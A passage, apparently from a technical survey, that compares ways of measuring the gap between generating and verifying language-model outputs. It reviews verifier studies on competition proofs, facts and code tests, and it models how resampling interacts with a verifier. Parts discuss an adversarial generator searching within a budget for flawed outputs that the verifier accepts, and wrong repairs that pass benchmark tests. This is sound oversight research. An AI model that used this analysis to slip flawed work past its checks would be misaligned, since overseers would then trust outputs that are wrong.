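This is positive whenever the verifier accepts correct outputs more often than flawed ones. The solve rate p affects the size of the gain but not its sign, except when p is 0 or 1 and filtering can't change anything. In the example, filtering with A raises the share of correct outputs from 90% to 92.2%, and filtering with B raises it to 99.9%. B now has the larger gap because the filtering gain ignores the 180 correct outputs that B discards, even though replacing them requires generating more outputs.

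Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the same quantity "verifier gain" and argue that a verifier's accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of its usefulness. They tested whether verifier gain predicts the actual benefit of resampling in 144 solver-verifier pairings. In each pairing, the solver kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer or ten attempts had passed. If the verifier accepted none, the last answer was used. The predicted gain tracked the actual gain, and did so more closely with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three.

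The way researchers average over questions can greatly affect the measured gain from verification. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a solve rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a solve rate of 10%. A verifier accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. Overall, the solve rate is 50% and 90% of the accepted answers are correct, which looks like a gain of 40 percentage points. But on any single question, the verifier treats right and wrong answers the same, so it would improve nothing under Lu and colleagues' resampling rule.

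Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoid this by sampling 64 answers to each question, calculating the pass rate among the accepted ones, and then averaging across questions. If the verifier rejects all 64, they use the generator's ordinary pass rate. A verifier that rejects everything therefore has a gain of zero, the same as one that accepts everything.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement on that question. They introduce it because a generator that is already 99% accurate can't gain more than one percentage point, however good the verifier is. Its remaining errors are also likely to be subtle. The absolute and relative gaps can even differ in sign. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters that checked its own solutions to small Sudoku puzzles, the absolute gap was +0.04% and the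 relative gap −0.61%. The relative gap gives more weight to puzzles that the model already solves often, so losses there can outweigh gains elsewhere. (Both figures are small enough that chance may explain them.)

The filtering gain can also be truly negative. Song and colleagues found gaps of zero or less for nearly all verification methods in small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B on mathematics problems, even though the models solved a fair number of them. In these cases, the answers a model preferred were no more likely to be right than its other answers.

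The two definitions can give different results for factual questions because their candidate answers come from different sources. Song and colleagues used filtering, which can only select from answers the model has already generated. They found gaps below one percentage point on trivia questions and concluded that models can't improve on these questions by checking themselves. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and supplied the correct answer as a candidate. They found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. If a model recognises an answer it never produces, the gap is large by Davidson and colleagues' method but zero by filtering.

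### Gaps from picking one answer

Some definitions compare the quality of answers chosen by different judges. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) was an early example. It compares three abilities of a model: generating answers, discriminating between good and bad ones, and writing critiques that point out flaws. The generating score is the average quality of one answer. The discriminating score is the average quality of the answer that the model's own discriminator ranks best out of N. The critiquing score is calculated the same way, except that the ranking is based on a human's judgment of how severe the flaws described in the model's critiques are. The main experiments used N = 2.

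The gaps are the differences between these scores. If discriminating scores higher than generating, the model can tell to some extent when its own answers are poor. If discriminating scores higher than critiquing, the model may be detecting flaws it fails to explain to a person. The paper found that both discriminating and critiquing beat generating except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Discriminating beat critiquing on summaries and a logic task, but critiquing scored higher on addition and reading comprehension. This may be because the human checks each critique, so the model can propose flaws it isn't sure about.

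The paper gives two reasons for having the discriminator choose between two answers instead of measuring its accuracy. Models of different sizes produce different proportions of flawed answers, so a discriminator's accuracy would depend on whether its training had prepared it for the right proportion. A discriminator can also raise its accuracy by recognising which questions are difficult, as in the example with easy and hard questions above, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

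Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the name for something close to the opposite. A model gives K answers to each question, and Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of them is correct. The verifier then selects one answer per question. The gap is

Pass@K − share of questions where the selected answer is correct.

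A perfect verifier has a gap of zero here. A large gap means the model generated correct answers and the verifier failed to find them.

Suppose a model's first answer is right on 60% of questions, at least one of its 100 answers is right on 95% (Pass@K), and the answer the verifier selects is right on 80%. The selected answer improves on the first by 20 points, which is similar to the gap Song and colleagues measure, and falls short of Pass@K by 15 points, which is the gap Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure. The two gaps always add up to the difference between Pass@K and the first answer's accuracy, here 35 points. If a better verifier raises the selected answer's accuracy to 90%, the first gap grows to 30 points and the second shrinks to 5. A reader who sees that a method "increased the generation-verification gap" has to find out which gap is meant before judging whether the method helped.

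This gap also depends on K. If the model gives 1,000 answers and Pass@K rises to 98% while the selected answer is still right on 80% of questions, the gap grows from 15 points to 18 even though the verifier selects no worse than before. On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses can also raise Pass@K. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 99% of the time.

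### Differences in cost

Many people who say that verifying is easier than generating mean that it takes less time or money. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a solution is trivial. He also notes that the code for a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while checking that the site works is quick. Leike similarly compares the hours spent writing a conference paper with the hours spent reviewing it.

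The gap compares the effort of generating with the effort of verifying, but it leaves out the verifier's error rate. A verifier that accepts everything takes no effort to run, so the comparison is informative only if the easy check is also reliable enough for its purpose. A few minutes of clicking will show that a website loads and displays photographs, but not that it keeps private photographs private.

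The rules of Sudoku allow a sound and complete check, so any unreliability comes from the verifier applying them. Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four puzzles and explicit instructions for checking a solution. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own verdicts lowered this by 0.07 percentage points. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that even this simple check takes a level of reasoning that the smaller models lack. The difference in computation between solving and checking a Sudoku depends on the puzzle and the best checking method, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular verifier.

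*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines the verification gap as a list of domains that lack a good verifier, rather than as a number. A good verifier is one whose acceptances reliably indicate correctness, that uses far fewer resources than generating a candidate, and that a generator can't learn to fool through training. The paper contends that such verifiers exist only in formal domains such as proof checking, running programs and the rules of games. Its definition is the only one here that considers a generator working against the verifier.

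### Balanced accuracy

A and B ranked as they did on accuracy because correct outputs outnumbered flawed ones nine to one, so that each percentage point of c counted nine times as much as a point of r. Balanced accuracy removes this weighting by averaging the two rates:

balanced accuracy = (c + r) / 2.

Balanced accuracy is 0.615 for A and 0.895 for B, at any solve rate. Tossing a coin, accepting everything and rejecting everything all score 0.5. Balanced accuracy is also the chance of picking the correct output from a pair in which one is correct and one is flawed, assuming that the two verdicts are independent and a coin toss breaks ties.

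At a solve rate of 90%, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | A | B | Accepts everything | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | +0.007 | −0.081 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Gain from filtering | +0.022 | +0.099 | 0 | Undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.615 | 0.895 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flawed outputs accepted per 1,000 | 75 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that judges used to compare language models should be chosen by this measure. In one of their examples, 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scored higher on plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) because most responses were harmless, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), which gives the two rates equal weight.

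Their main argument is that a judge shrinks the true difference between two models, multiplying it by c − f. This quantity is known as Youden's index, and it rises with balanced accuracy. Suppose two generators have solve rates of 90% and 80%. B accepts 72.1% of the first generator's outputs and 64.2% of the second's, so it measures a gap of 7.9 points instead of 10, while A measures a gap of only 2.3. In simulations with three random judges at a time, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% when choosing by accuracy.

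This is a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy for comparing models, as long as the judge's rate of each kind of error is the same for every model. But balanced accuracy leaves out several things that matter when deciding whether to trust an accepted output.

Balanced accuracy gives the two errors equal weight. A verifier with B's two rates swapped (c = 0.99 and r = 0.80) has the same balanced accuracy as B, but at a solve rate of 90% it accepts 20 flawed outputs per 1,000, while B accepts one. Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of c and r, which is low when either rate is low. A scores only 0.40 on this measure, but B and the swapped verifier still get the same score.

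Balanced accuracy also depends on which flawed outputs the test contains. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London". They also trained models on a fact and later on a corrected version of it. The models then generated the new answer, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. A test with randomly chosen wrong answers could miss this completely, while a test that used the old answer would show a false acceptance rate close to 1.

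A generator's flawed outputs could all be of the kind that B accepts, like the encoding bugs that the reviewer missed. B's r on them would then be 0, and its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.895 to 0.40, below the 0.50 expected from tossing a coin.

### False acceptance at a fixed completeness

A gap suited to the soundness question has to state how much correct work the verifier lets through and how hard the generator tried to get flawed work accepted. One way to build it is to set a target γ for completeness, say 0.9, and adjust the verifier until an honest generator with a correct answer gets it accepted with at least that probability. An adversarial generator then searches, within a stated budget N, for a flawed output to each task that the verifier will accept. Let F(γ, N) be the share of tasks on which it succeeds. The gap is

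γ − F(γ, N).

A verifier that accepts at random with probability γ has a gap of zero if the adversary gets one try, and a negative gap if the adversary gets more than one. A gap close to γ means that the adversary's search almost never succeeded.

Holding completeness fixed is necessary because a verifier can always reduce its false acceptance rate by rejecting more answers, correct and incorrect alike. Zhang and colleagues face this trade-off in deciding how many checks a human reviewer should make. The soundness target sets a minimum number of checks and the completeness target sets a maximum, and if the checks are poorly chosen, no number meets both targets. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) is a precedent for holding one error rate fixed, though it fixes the rate of false acceptances rather than false rejections. It sets a reward model's threshold so that a chosen share of incorrect answers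 in a calibration set passes, then reports the true and false acceptance rates on new problems.

The choice of γ can change which verifier looks better. Suppose A and B can be adjusted only by overturning some verdicts at random. Rejecting 18% of what A accepts lowers its c to 0.80, where A accepts 61% of flawed outputs and B accepts 1%. Accepting 90% of what B rejects raises its c to 0.98, where B accepts 90% of flawed outputs and A accepts 75%. The two verifiers accept the same share of flawed outputs at a c of about 0.94. Most real verifiers produce a score with a movable threshold, which usually gives a better trade-off than overturning verdicts at random, but a low false acceptance rate measured at one level of completeness still can't be assumed to hold at another.

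c is also only a stand-in for completeness in this calculation. If the honest generator can rewrite a correct answer that the verifier has rejected, it may reach 0.98 with B as it is. A fair comparison would therefore give the honest generator a stated budget too.

The number of tries an adversary gets matters because verifiers with the same average false acceptance rate can perform very differently under repeated attempts. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of flawed outputs. If each new flawed output has an independent 2% chance of acceptance on every task, a generator that can see the verdicts will get one accepted on 64% of tasks within 50 tries and on 98% within 200. If the verifier instead accepts every flawed output on 2% of tasks and none on the rest, the generator will succeed on only 2% of tasks, however many times it tries. Testing one flawed output per task can't distinguish the two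 verifiers, because the expected acceptance rate is 2% for both.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a related result for a generator that isn't adversarial. A system samples N answers and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. Its success rate is lower than it would be with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, by at most N times the average false acceptance rate. If that rate is 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point at N = 10, but at N = 1,000 the bound reaches 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing.

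A budget should specify the number of tries and whether the generator sees the verdicts, has information about how the verifier works, or trains on what it learns, since each of these could make its search much more effective. The flawed outputs also have to be the generator's own errors, rather than synthetic ones or another model's, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes.

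With a budget of one output and a generator that ignores the verifier, F is the false acceptance rate f at the chosen completeness. With an unlimited budget and every possible generator, F is a soundness error averaged over tasks. Any experiment falls between these cases and gives only a lower bound on what a better search would find. Even for the same search, if it fails on all 300 tasks in a random sample, its true success rate could still be about 1%, because a search with that rate would fail on all 300 about 5% of the time.

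## Tests on fixed collections of outputs

Most published error rates for verifiers come from collections of outputs that researchers put together without regard to what the verifier accepts. These rates give c and f for the generators that supplied the outputs. The test is mild because nobody has tried to make the verifier accept flawed outputs. A verifier that accepts many of them anyway is unlikely to do better against a generator that adapts to it, and one that accepts few may still do worse against such a generator.

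### Checking olympiad proofs step by step

Pandit and colleagues had three 2025 models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) write solutions to 80 recent mathematics competition problems in numbered steps, without search or code tools. After they dropped unsuitable responses, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, graded every step. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The annotators marked 1,080 steps, or 58%, as correct.

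Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 verifiers on these steps. Of these, 23 were language models that received instructions to judge each step, and six were process reward models, which give each step a score. For each verifier, the main results give the balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean of c and r. These two numbers are enough to recover both rates. If m is the balanced accuracy and h is the harmonic mean, the rates are

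m ± √(m(m − h)).

For GPT-4.1, m is 56.17 and h is 24.66, so the rates are 98.2% and 14.1%. The paper's appendix confirms that the higher rate is c, so GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps and rejected only 14% of the flawed ones.

Its accuracy on all the steps was therefore about 63%, five points above the 58% that were correct to begin with. By the accuracy gap, verification wins, even though GPT-4.1 accepted 670 of the 780 flawed steps. (The comparison is between GPT-4.1's checking and the work of three other models, so it doesn't tell us how well GPT-4.1 would have solved the problems.)

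The same calculation for some of the other language models gives:

| Verifier | Accepts correct steps | Rejects flawed steps | Flawed steps accepted, of 780 | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 166 | +0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 439 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 670 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 701 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 13% | 677 | −0.03 |

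Of the 23 language models, 22 have a positive gap on these steps, but 16 of them rejected fewer than half of the flawed steps. The one with a negative gap, Qwen2.5-7B, caught more flawed steps than Llama-3.3-70B did. Its gap is negative because it also rejected 168 correct steps.

Pandit and colleagues compare verifying with solving only for the three models that wrote the solutions, each checking its own work. They take the higher verification rates as grounds for some optimism that verifiers "may not necessarily need to be as powerful as frontier generators" to find errors reliably. Their other results give less reason for optimism, because c rises towards 100% and r falls towards zero as verifiers get weaker, and the order of the verifiers roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues themselves suggest that some solving ability may be a prerequisite for verifying.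 The models date from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence of how well today's models check proofs. But a positive gap can hide a low r for arithmetic reasons, which apply to newer models too.

The weaker verifiers accepted some steps that look fine as written but leave out part of the argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but had proved it only at a single point. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases and omitted one, and the same verifier accepted that too.

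### Rejecting a solution and finding its mistake

The rates depend on what counts as one output. The annotators marked a step as flawed if it rested on an earlier mistake, even when its own logic was sound. If a solution says that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps are flawed. Flawed solutions averaged about five flawed steps, so the 780 flawed steps come from far fewer separate mistakes. A verifier that overlooks the first mistake may well approve all the steps that follow from it.

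If a solution counts as correct only when every step is correct, 42 of the 200 solutions were correct. GPT-4.1 accepted 41 of these and 126 of the 158 flawed ones, so about three quarters of the solutions it accepted were flawed. Yet its accuracy gap is larger for whole solutions (+0.155) than for steps, because so few solutions were correct. GPT-5 accepted 36 correct solutions and 10 flawed ones.

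Counting by solution makes a verifier look stricter, because a single rejected step rejects the whole solution. This improves r and worsens c. UniversalPRM-7B, a process reward model, accepted 80% of correct steps but only 28% of correct solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 96% of flawed solutions, but it also rejected 82% of correct ones.

A verifier can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight has mostly asked whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they identify the actual problem. They argue that without knowing whether judges do so, we can be less confident that a method will work on new cases. Pandit and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of how often verifiers reject a flawed solution without finding its first mistake. GPT-5's verdicts on individual steps led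 it to reject 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but they correctly located the first mistake in only 107. GPT-4.1 rejected 32 and located the first mistake in 10. In some of the remaining rejections, the model may have caught a real error later in the solution, but in others it must have objected to a correct step.

Pandit and colleagues also tried giving the verifiers more computation. When the open model gpt-oss-20B reasoned for longer, its harmonic mean rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments barely helped. They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so reasoning carefully about each step helps more than collecting many quick judgments. The quick judgments may also have had the same errors, which voting doesn't remove.

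A verifier's score can depend heavily on the choice of collection. On an earlier benchmark, ProcessBench, Llama-3.3-70B had a harmonic mean of 58.0 for finding the first mistake. Here it had 2.5, because it found the first mistake in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. ProcessBench has easier problems, and weaker models wrote its solutions, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters more.

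### Harder problems and stronger generators

Zhou and colleagues varied problem difficulty and generator strength separately. They had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the reference, regardless of the reasoning. Wherever possible, each verifier judged four correct and four wrong answers from each generator on each problem.

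Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. After looking at individual cases, the researchers suggest that verifiers accept fewer correct answers on hard problems partly because they often work out their own solution and compare. When their own solution is wrong, which is more likely on a hard problem, they reject a correct answer because it doesn't match.

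A simple model shows what this kind of checking would do to both rates. Suppose a verifier solves the problem itself and accepts an answer only if it agrees. Let s be its chance of solving the problem, and let m be the chance that, when it gets the problem wrong, its answer is the same as the generator's wrong answer. Then

c = s and f = (1 − s)m.

On a hard problem, s might be 0.2. If the answer could be any number, two wrong answers may rarely coincide, so m might be 0.05. The verifier then accepts 20% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones. If there are only three or four options and one of them is tempting, m might be 0.5, and the verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers, twice its rate for correct ones. Zhou and colleagues found verifiers doing worse than a coin toss on hard problems in natural-language reasoning, where all the questions were multiple choice. However, the model leaves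 a lot out. It predicts that rejection rates rise on easier problems, but they did so only for two language models trained to reason at length before answering.

Generator strength showed the opposite pattern. Verifiers accepted a slightly larger share of correct answers from stronger generators but rejected a much smaller share of wrong ones. To control for problem difficulty, Zhou and colleagues calculated rejection rates only on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, using one wrong answer per generator for each problem.

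The largest drop they describe now appears in discussions of training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a rejection rate that falls from 0.68 to 0.17 "as the generator gets stronger", in a passage on how verifiers perform when the generator changes. The figures come from one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, which rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The two generators are separate models, and neither had trained against the verifier. The drop is therefore evidence that a rejection rate doesn't carry over from one generator to another, but only indirect evidence about training.

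The decline may have other causes. The verifier and the stronger generator come from the same family of models and may share blind spots, but Zhou and colleagues saw the same general decline for nearly all their verifiers. Some reference answers may also be wrong. A strong model makes fewer real errors, so a larger share of its answers marked wrong will actually be correct, and a good verifier will accept them. This could account for part of the decline, but probably not most of it. If the verifier still caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's real errors, about three quarters of that model's answers marked wrong would have to be correct to bring the rate down to 17%.

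Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak generators tend to contradict themselves, and the verifier can notice the contradictions. When a strong generator misses a case early, the rest of its solution follows consistently from the mistake. Pandit and colleagues found something similar in the competition proofs. Verifiers most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the most trouble catching Gemini's mistakes.

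A better generator can therefore make fewer mistakes without reducing the number that the verifier accepts. Suppose the weaker generator is right half the time and the stronger one 80% of the time (these solve rates are invented). With the two rejection rates above, the verifier accepts 160 flawed answers out of 1,000 from the weaker generator and 166 out of 1,000 from the stronger one. A larger share of the stronger generator's accepted answers is still correct, but the verifier does little to raise that share.

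Overall, models that solved more problems also verified better. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was close to linear. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, and in the other two domains it hardly rose with the verifier's ability. The strongest verifiers in this study are well behind current ones, so the level of that plateau has probably changed. These data can't show whether there is still a plateau on problems that are hard for current models.

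### Factual questions and the tendency to accept

A verifier can check a proof by working through it, but when it checks a remembered fact, it can usually rely only on its own memory. Davidson and colleagues tested models from 2026 on stock index closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which the web covers to different degrees. For each fact, they asked the model to state the value, judge the correct value and judge a corrupted one.

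When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about such a score, and Alice is right. If both ask the model to confirm their version, it confirms only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's 2%, both 10%, and neither 18%. These figures are calculated by multiplying the rates for single scores, which assumes that the model's two verdicts are independent.

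Verification clearly beats generation here, but the result again depends on which wrong answers the test includes. Davidson and colleagues also asked models whether a given song had held a given place in the weekly American music chart. Models rejected a random song from the top ten more often than the song that had held the same place a week earlier or later. A near miss from the model's own training data is more likely to get past a verifier than a random error, and a generator that has partly memorized the chart seems likely to produce such near misses.

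Davidson and colleagues also measured models' tendency to say yes, as c minus r. More reasoning left the GPT-5.4 models' overall verification accuracy about the same but made them more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. In the Gemini 3 models, more reasoning reduced the tendency to say yes. Smaller models in both families did worse overall, and Davidson and colleagues report that reducing a model's size hurts its ability to reject incorrect statements more than its ability to accept correct ones.

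This lean toward accepting seems to be common. *Checking the Checkers* finds that verifiers built from language models mostly err by accepting, with exceptions such as AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model that rejected so many right answers. The lean can have two causes, which call for different remedies. A verifier may be able to tell good outputs from bad but set its threshold for accepting too low, in which case a stricter instruction or threshold should help. Or it may accept flawed outputs because it fails to detect the flaws. GPT-5.4's shift looks like the first, since c rose as r fell and the average hardly changed. The weak verifiers of competition proofs look more like the second. Between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, r drops by 65 points while c gains only four. GPT-4.1 accepts correct steps just 12 points more often than flawed ones, so a stricter threshold would mostly make it reject more of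 both.

Davidson and colleagues' training experiments give another reason to interpret the gap between verifying and generating carefully, because it widened while the models got worse at both. The researchers taught open models a set of invented facts, then continued training them on unrelated facts. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts, while their ability to recognise them faded more slowly and settled at a higher level.

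### Planting flaws on purpose

All these tests need someone who knows which outputs are correct. That is a problem for oversight, where the outputs of interest are the ones people can't judge reliably. In his talk on supervising AI, Leike says a good test task should come from real use, be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and have some way of knowing the right verdict. Tasks that meet the first two conditions tend not to meet the third.

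He gets around this by taking an answer that an AI system gave to a real request and having a person or a model introduce a flaw. The researcher may not know whether the original answer was right, but she knows that the new version is worse, and where. She then runs a randomised trial in which each evaluator sees only one of the two versions and works either alone or with an AI assistant. The evaluator has to say which version it is or, better, find the flaw. The assistant helps if evaluators who have it find more of the planted flaws than those who work alone.

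In an early test of this kind, from the work on self-critiquing models described above, evaluators received summaries along with flaws that a model claimed to have found in them. Some summaries contained flaws that a person had deliberately inserted. Evaluators found more flaws with the model's critiques than without them, about 50% more according to Recchia and colleagues.

The trial measures how often evaluators find planted flaws, but people usually want to know how often they would find real ones. The difference matters when someone uses the result to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose a researcher plants 50 flaws in a large program, and a reviewer finds 40 of them along with 12 that were already there. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the program had about 15 real flaws and three are left. If the reviewer finds real flaws only half as often, it had about 30 and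 18 are left. The researcher can't tell from the reviewer's results which estimate is right.

Planted flaws can be too easy to find. When an audience member asked why people seemed to find more planted flaws than flaws in the AI's own summaries, Leike answered that the people who planted them had not made them hard to find. Another audience member objected that evaluators might detect the editing rather than the flaw, because any change can disturb a text's style or statistics. Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult, and added that an AI assistant might be good at recognizing what a model writes when asked to insert an error. One remedy would be to also include answers with harmless edits, since evaluators who flag those are reacting to the edit.

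A planted flaw may also clash with the text around it. If someone changes one line in the middle of a correct proof, the later lines still follow from the original line, and a careful reader can notice the contradiction. Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest that a strong generator carries its own mistake through consistently. People also plant the errors they think of, which may not be the ones that the generator makes and the verifier shares. For reasons like these, Pandit and colleagues chose not to alter any solutions, and they criticise an earlier benchmark in which a language model had inserted errors into correct solutions.

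But planted flaws can also be harder to catch than natural ones. Leike suggests using AI systems to make them subtle, or having people write many and keeping only those that other people miss. A filtered collection may be a good test of whether an assistant adds anything, but the average rejection rate will be lower than on ordinary work. A planted flaw may also appear only once, while a natural mistake in a proof often spoils several steps and gives the verifier several chances to notice it.

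Recchia and colleagues combine several approaches in five datasets of long answers to hard questions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. Experts confirmed that answers were correct or marked where the reasoning went wrong. For some datasets, they found flawed answers by adversarial selection. For others, they prompted models to introduce flaws, which people then reviewed and sometimes improved or rewrote. Recchia and colleagues focused on errors serious enough to lead to a wrong conclusion. This makes the labels more certain, but it leaves out flaws that don't affect the conclusion in one case but might in another.

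Leading models varied a good deal in how well they critiqued these answers, both between models and between datasets, and on some datasets the experts did better than any model. This variation is useful for research on oversight because a model that does badly on a dataset can serve as the overseer of a stronger model there, and the annotations show whether the weaker model has found the real flaw. Results for a dataset with prompted flaws are still hard to compare with results for one with adversarially selected flaws, since any difference could come from the subject matter or from how the flaws were obtained.

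### Tests that make both errors

Tests that run code have these problems too, even though they look more objective than a language model's opinion. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair a fault in real software, and a fixed set of tests is used to judge the repair. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that found, for 28.5% of the tasks it sampled, a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

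In the same study, language models wrote new tests to close the loopholes, but 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the reference solution, which everyone had agreed was correct. Tests meant to reduce false acceptance therefore introduced false rejection, and on some of those tasks perhaps no correct repair could pass.

Unlike the other figures in this section, the 28.5% is the share of tasks for which somebody found at least one wrong repair that passes. The share of ordinary wrong repairs that pass could be much lower, so a benchmark score calculated from ordinary repairs could be roughly right. The 28.5% matters more to someone who plans to train a model on these tests.

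### Flaws too rare to appear in the collection

A fixed collection can also understate a verifier's completeness. GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 42 correct solutions to competition problems, which gives it a c of 86%. Nobody rewrote the 6 rejected solutions to see whether GPT-5 would accept clearer versions, so its completeness may be higher.

Fixed collections are limited as tests of soundness mainly because they don't contain every kind of flaw. Suppose a verifier always accepts a certain kind of flaw, which occurs in one out of 1,000 flawed solutions. A collection of 158 flawed solutions, the number that Pandit and colleagues had, has an 85% chance of containing no example of it. The verifier could reject all 158 and still have this weakness. A collection ten times as large would probably contain an example or two, but they would change the measured false acceptance rate by only about 0.1 percentage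 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

A user who takes outputs as they come will rarely encounter this flaw, so it hardly matters to her. It begins to matter when someone generates outputs in bulk. Among 1,000 flawed solutions, there is a 63% chance that at least one has this flaw, and the verifier will accept every solution that does.

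## Experiments that pick the output the verifier likes best

A verifier starts to affect which flaws reach the user as soon as someone uses it to choose among many outputs. This is the mildest form of optimisation pressure, because the generator stays the same and gets no information about the verifier. It is also very common, because it uses extra computing time to get better answers without any training. In repeated sampling, the generator produces outputs until the verifier accepts one. In best-of-N, it produces N outputs and the user keeps the one the verifier scores highest.

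### Sampling until the verifier accepts

With a solve rate p and acceptance rates c and f, each draw ends the search with a correct answer with probability pc, and with a flawed answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the generator tries again with the same chances as before. So whenever the search ends, the odds that the accepted answer is correct are

pc / ((1 − p)f) = p/(1 − p) × c/f.

The first factor is the odds that an unchecked answer is correct, and acceptance by the verifier multiplies those odds by c/f. The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger budget makes the verifier more likely to accept something but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. The search takes 1/(pc + (1 − p)f) draws on average.

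Suppose verifiers A and B from the earlier example check answers to a hard problem that the generator solves only 5% of the time. The third verifier in the table never accepts a flawed answer but rejects 90% of correct ones.

| Verifier | c | f | Average draws | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 6% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.01 | 20 | 81% |
| Very strict | 0.10 | 0 | 200 | 100% |

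Verifier A usually accepts the first or second answer, which is almost always wrong. Verifier B takes about 20 draws, as many as a perfect verifier would need. The very strict verifier takes ten times as long, but the answer it accepts is always right.

Extra sampling can therefore make up for lost completeness, but not for lost soundness. No amount of sampling will raise A's share of correct answers above 6%. If f is above zero, losing completeness also reduces the share of correct answers, because it lowers c/f. If B's c halved and its f stayed the same, its share would fall to 68%.

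Sampling can make up for low completeness only if more than one answer can be drawn. With a single draw, A delivers a correct answer 4.9% of the time and B 4.0%, because B sometimes rejects a correct answer and has no other to choose from. B does better from the second draw on. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found the same pattern with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. When the agent had one attempt at each repair, discarding attempts that a language model scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

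### When the rates vary between problems

For a single problem, the formula is exact if the draws are independent and p, c and f are the rates for that problem. But people usually know only averages over many problems, and a verifier may do worse on the hard ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The false acceptance rate can change too. If B accepted 5% of flawed answers on hard problems instead of 1%, only 46% of its accepted answers would be correct.

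An average can also make repeated sampling look worse than it is if the false acceptances are concentrated on a few problems. If B accepted every flawed answer on 1% of hard problems and none on the rest, enough draws would give a correct answer on about 99% of problems instead of 81%.

The solve rate also varies from problem to problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a set of 128 competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. On problems like these, nearly every answer that an imperfect verifier accepts is wrong, and enough samples will eventually include a wrong answer that it accepts.

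The draws can also be dependent. If a generator revises its answer in response to each verdict, its later attempts come from a different distribution, and they may pass more often without being correct more often.

### The ceiling on resampling

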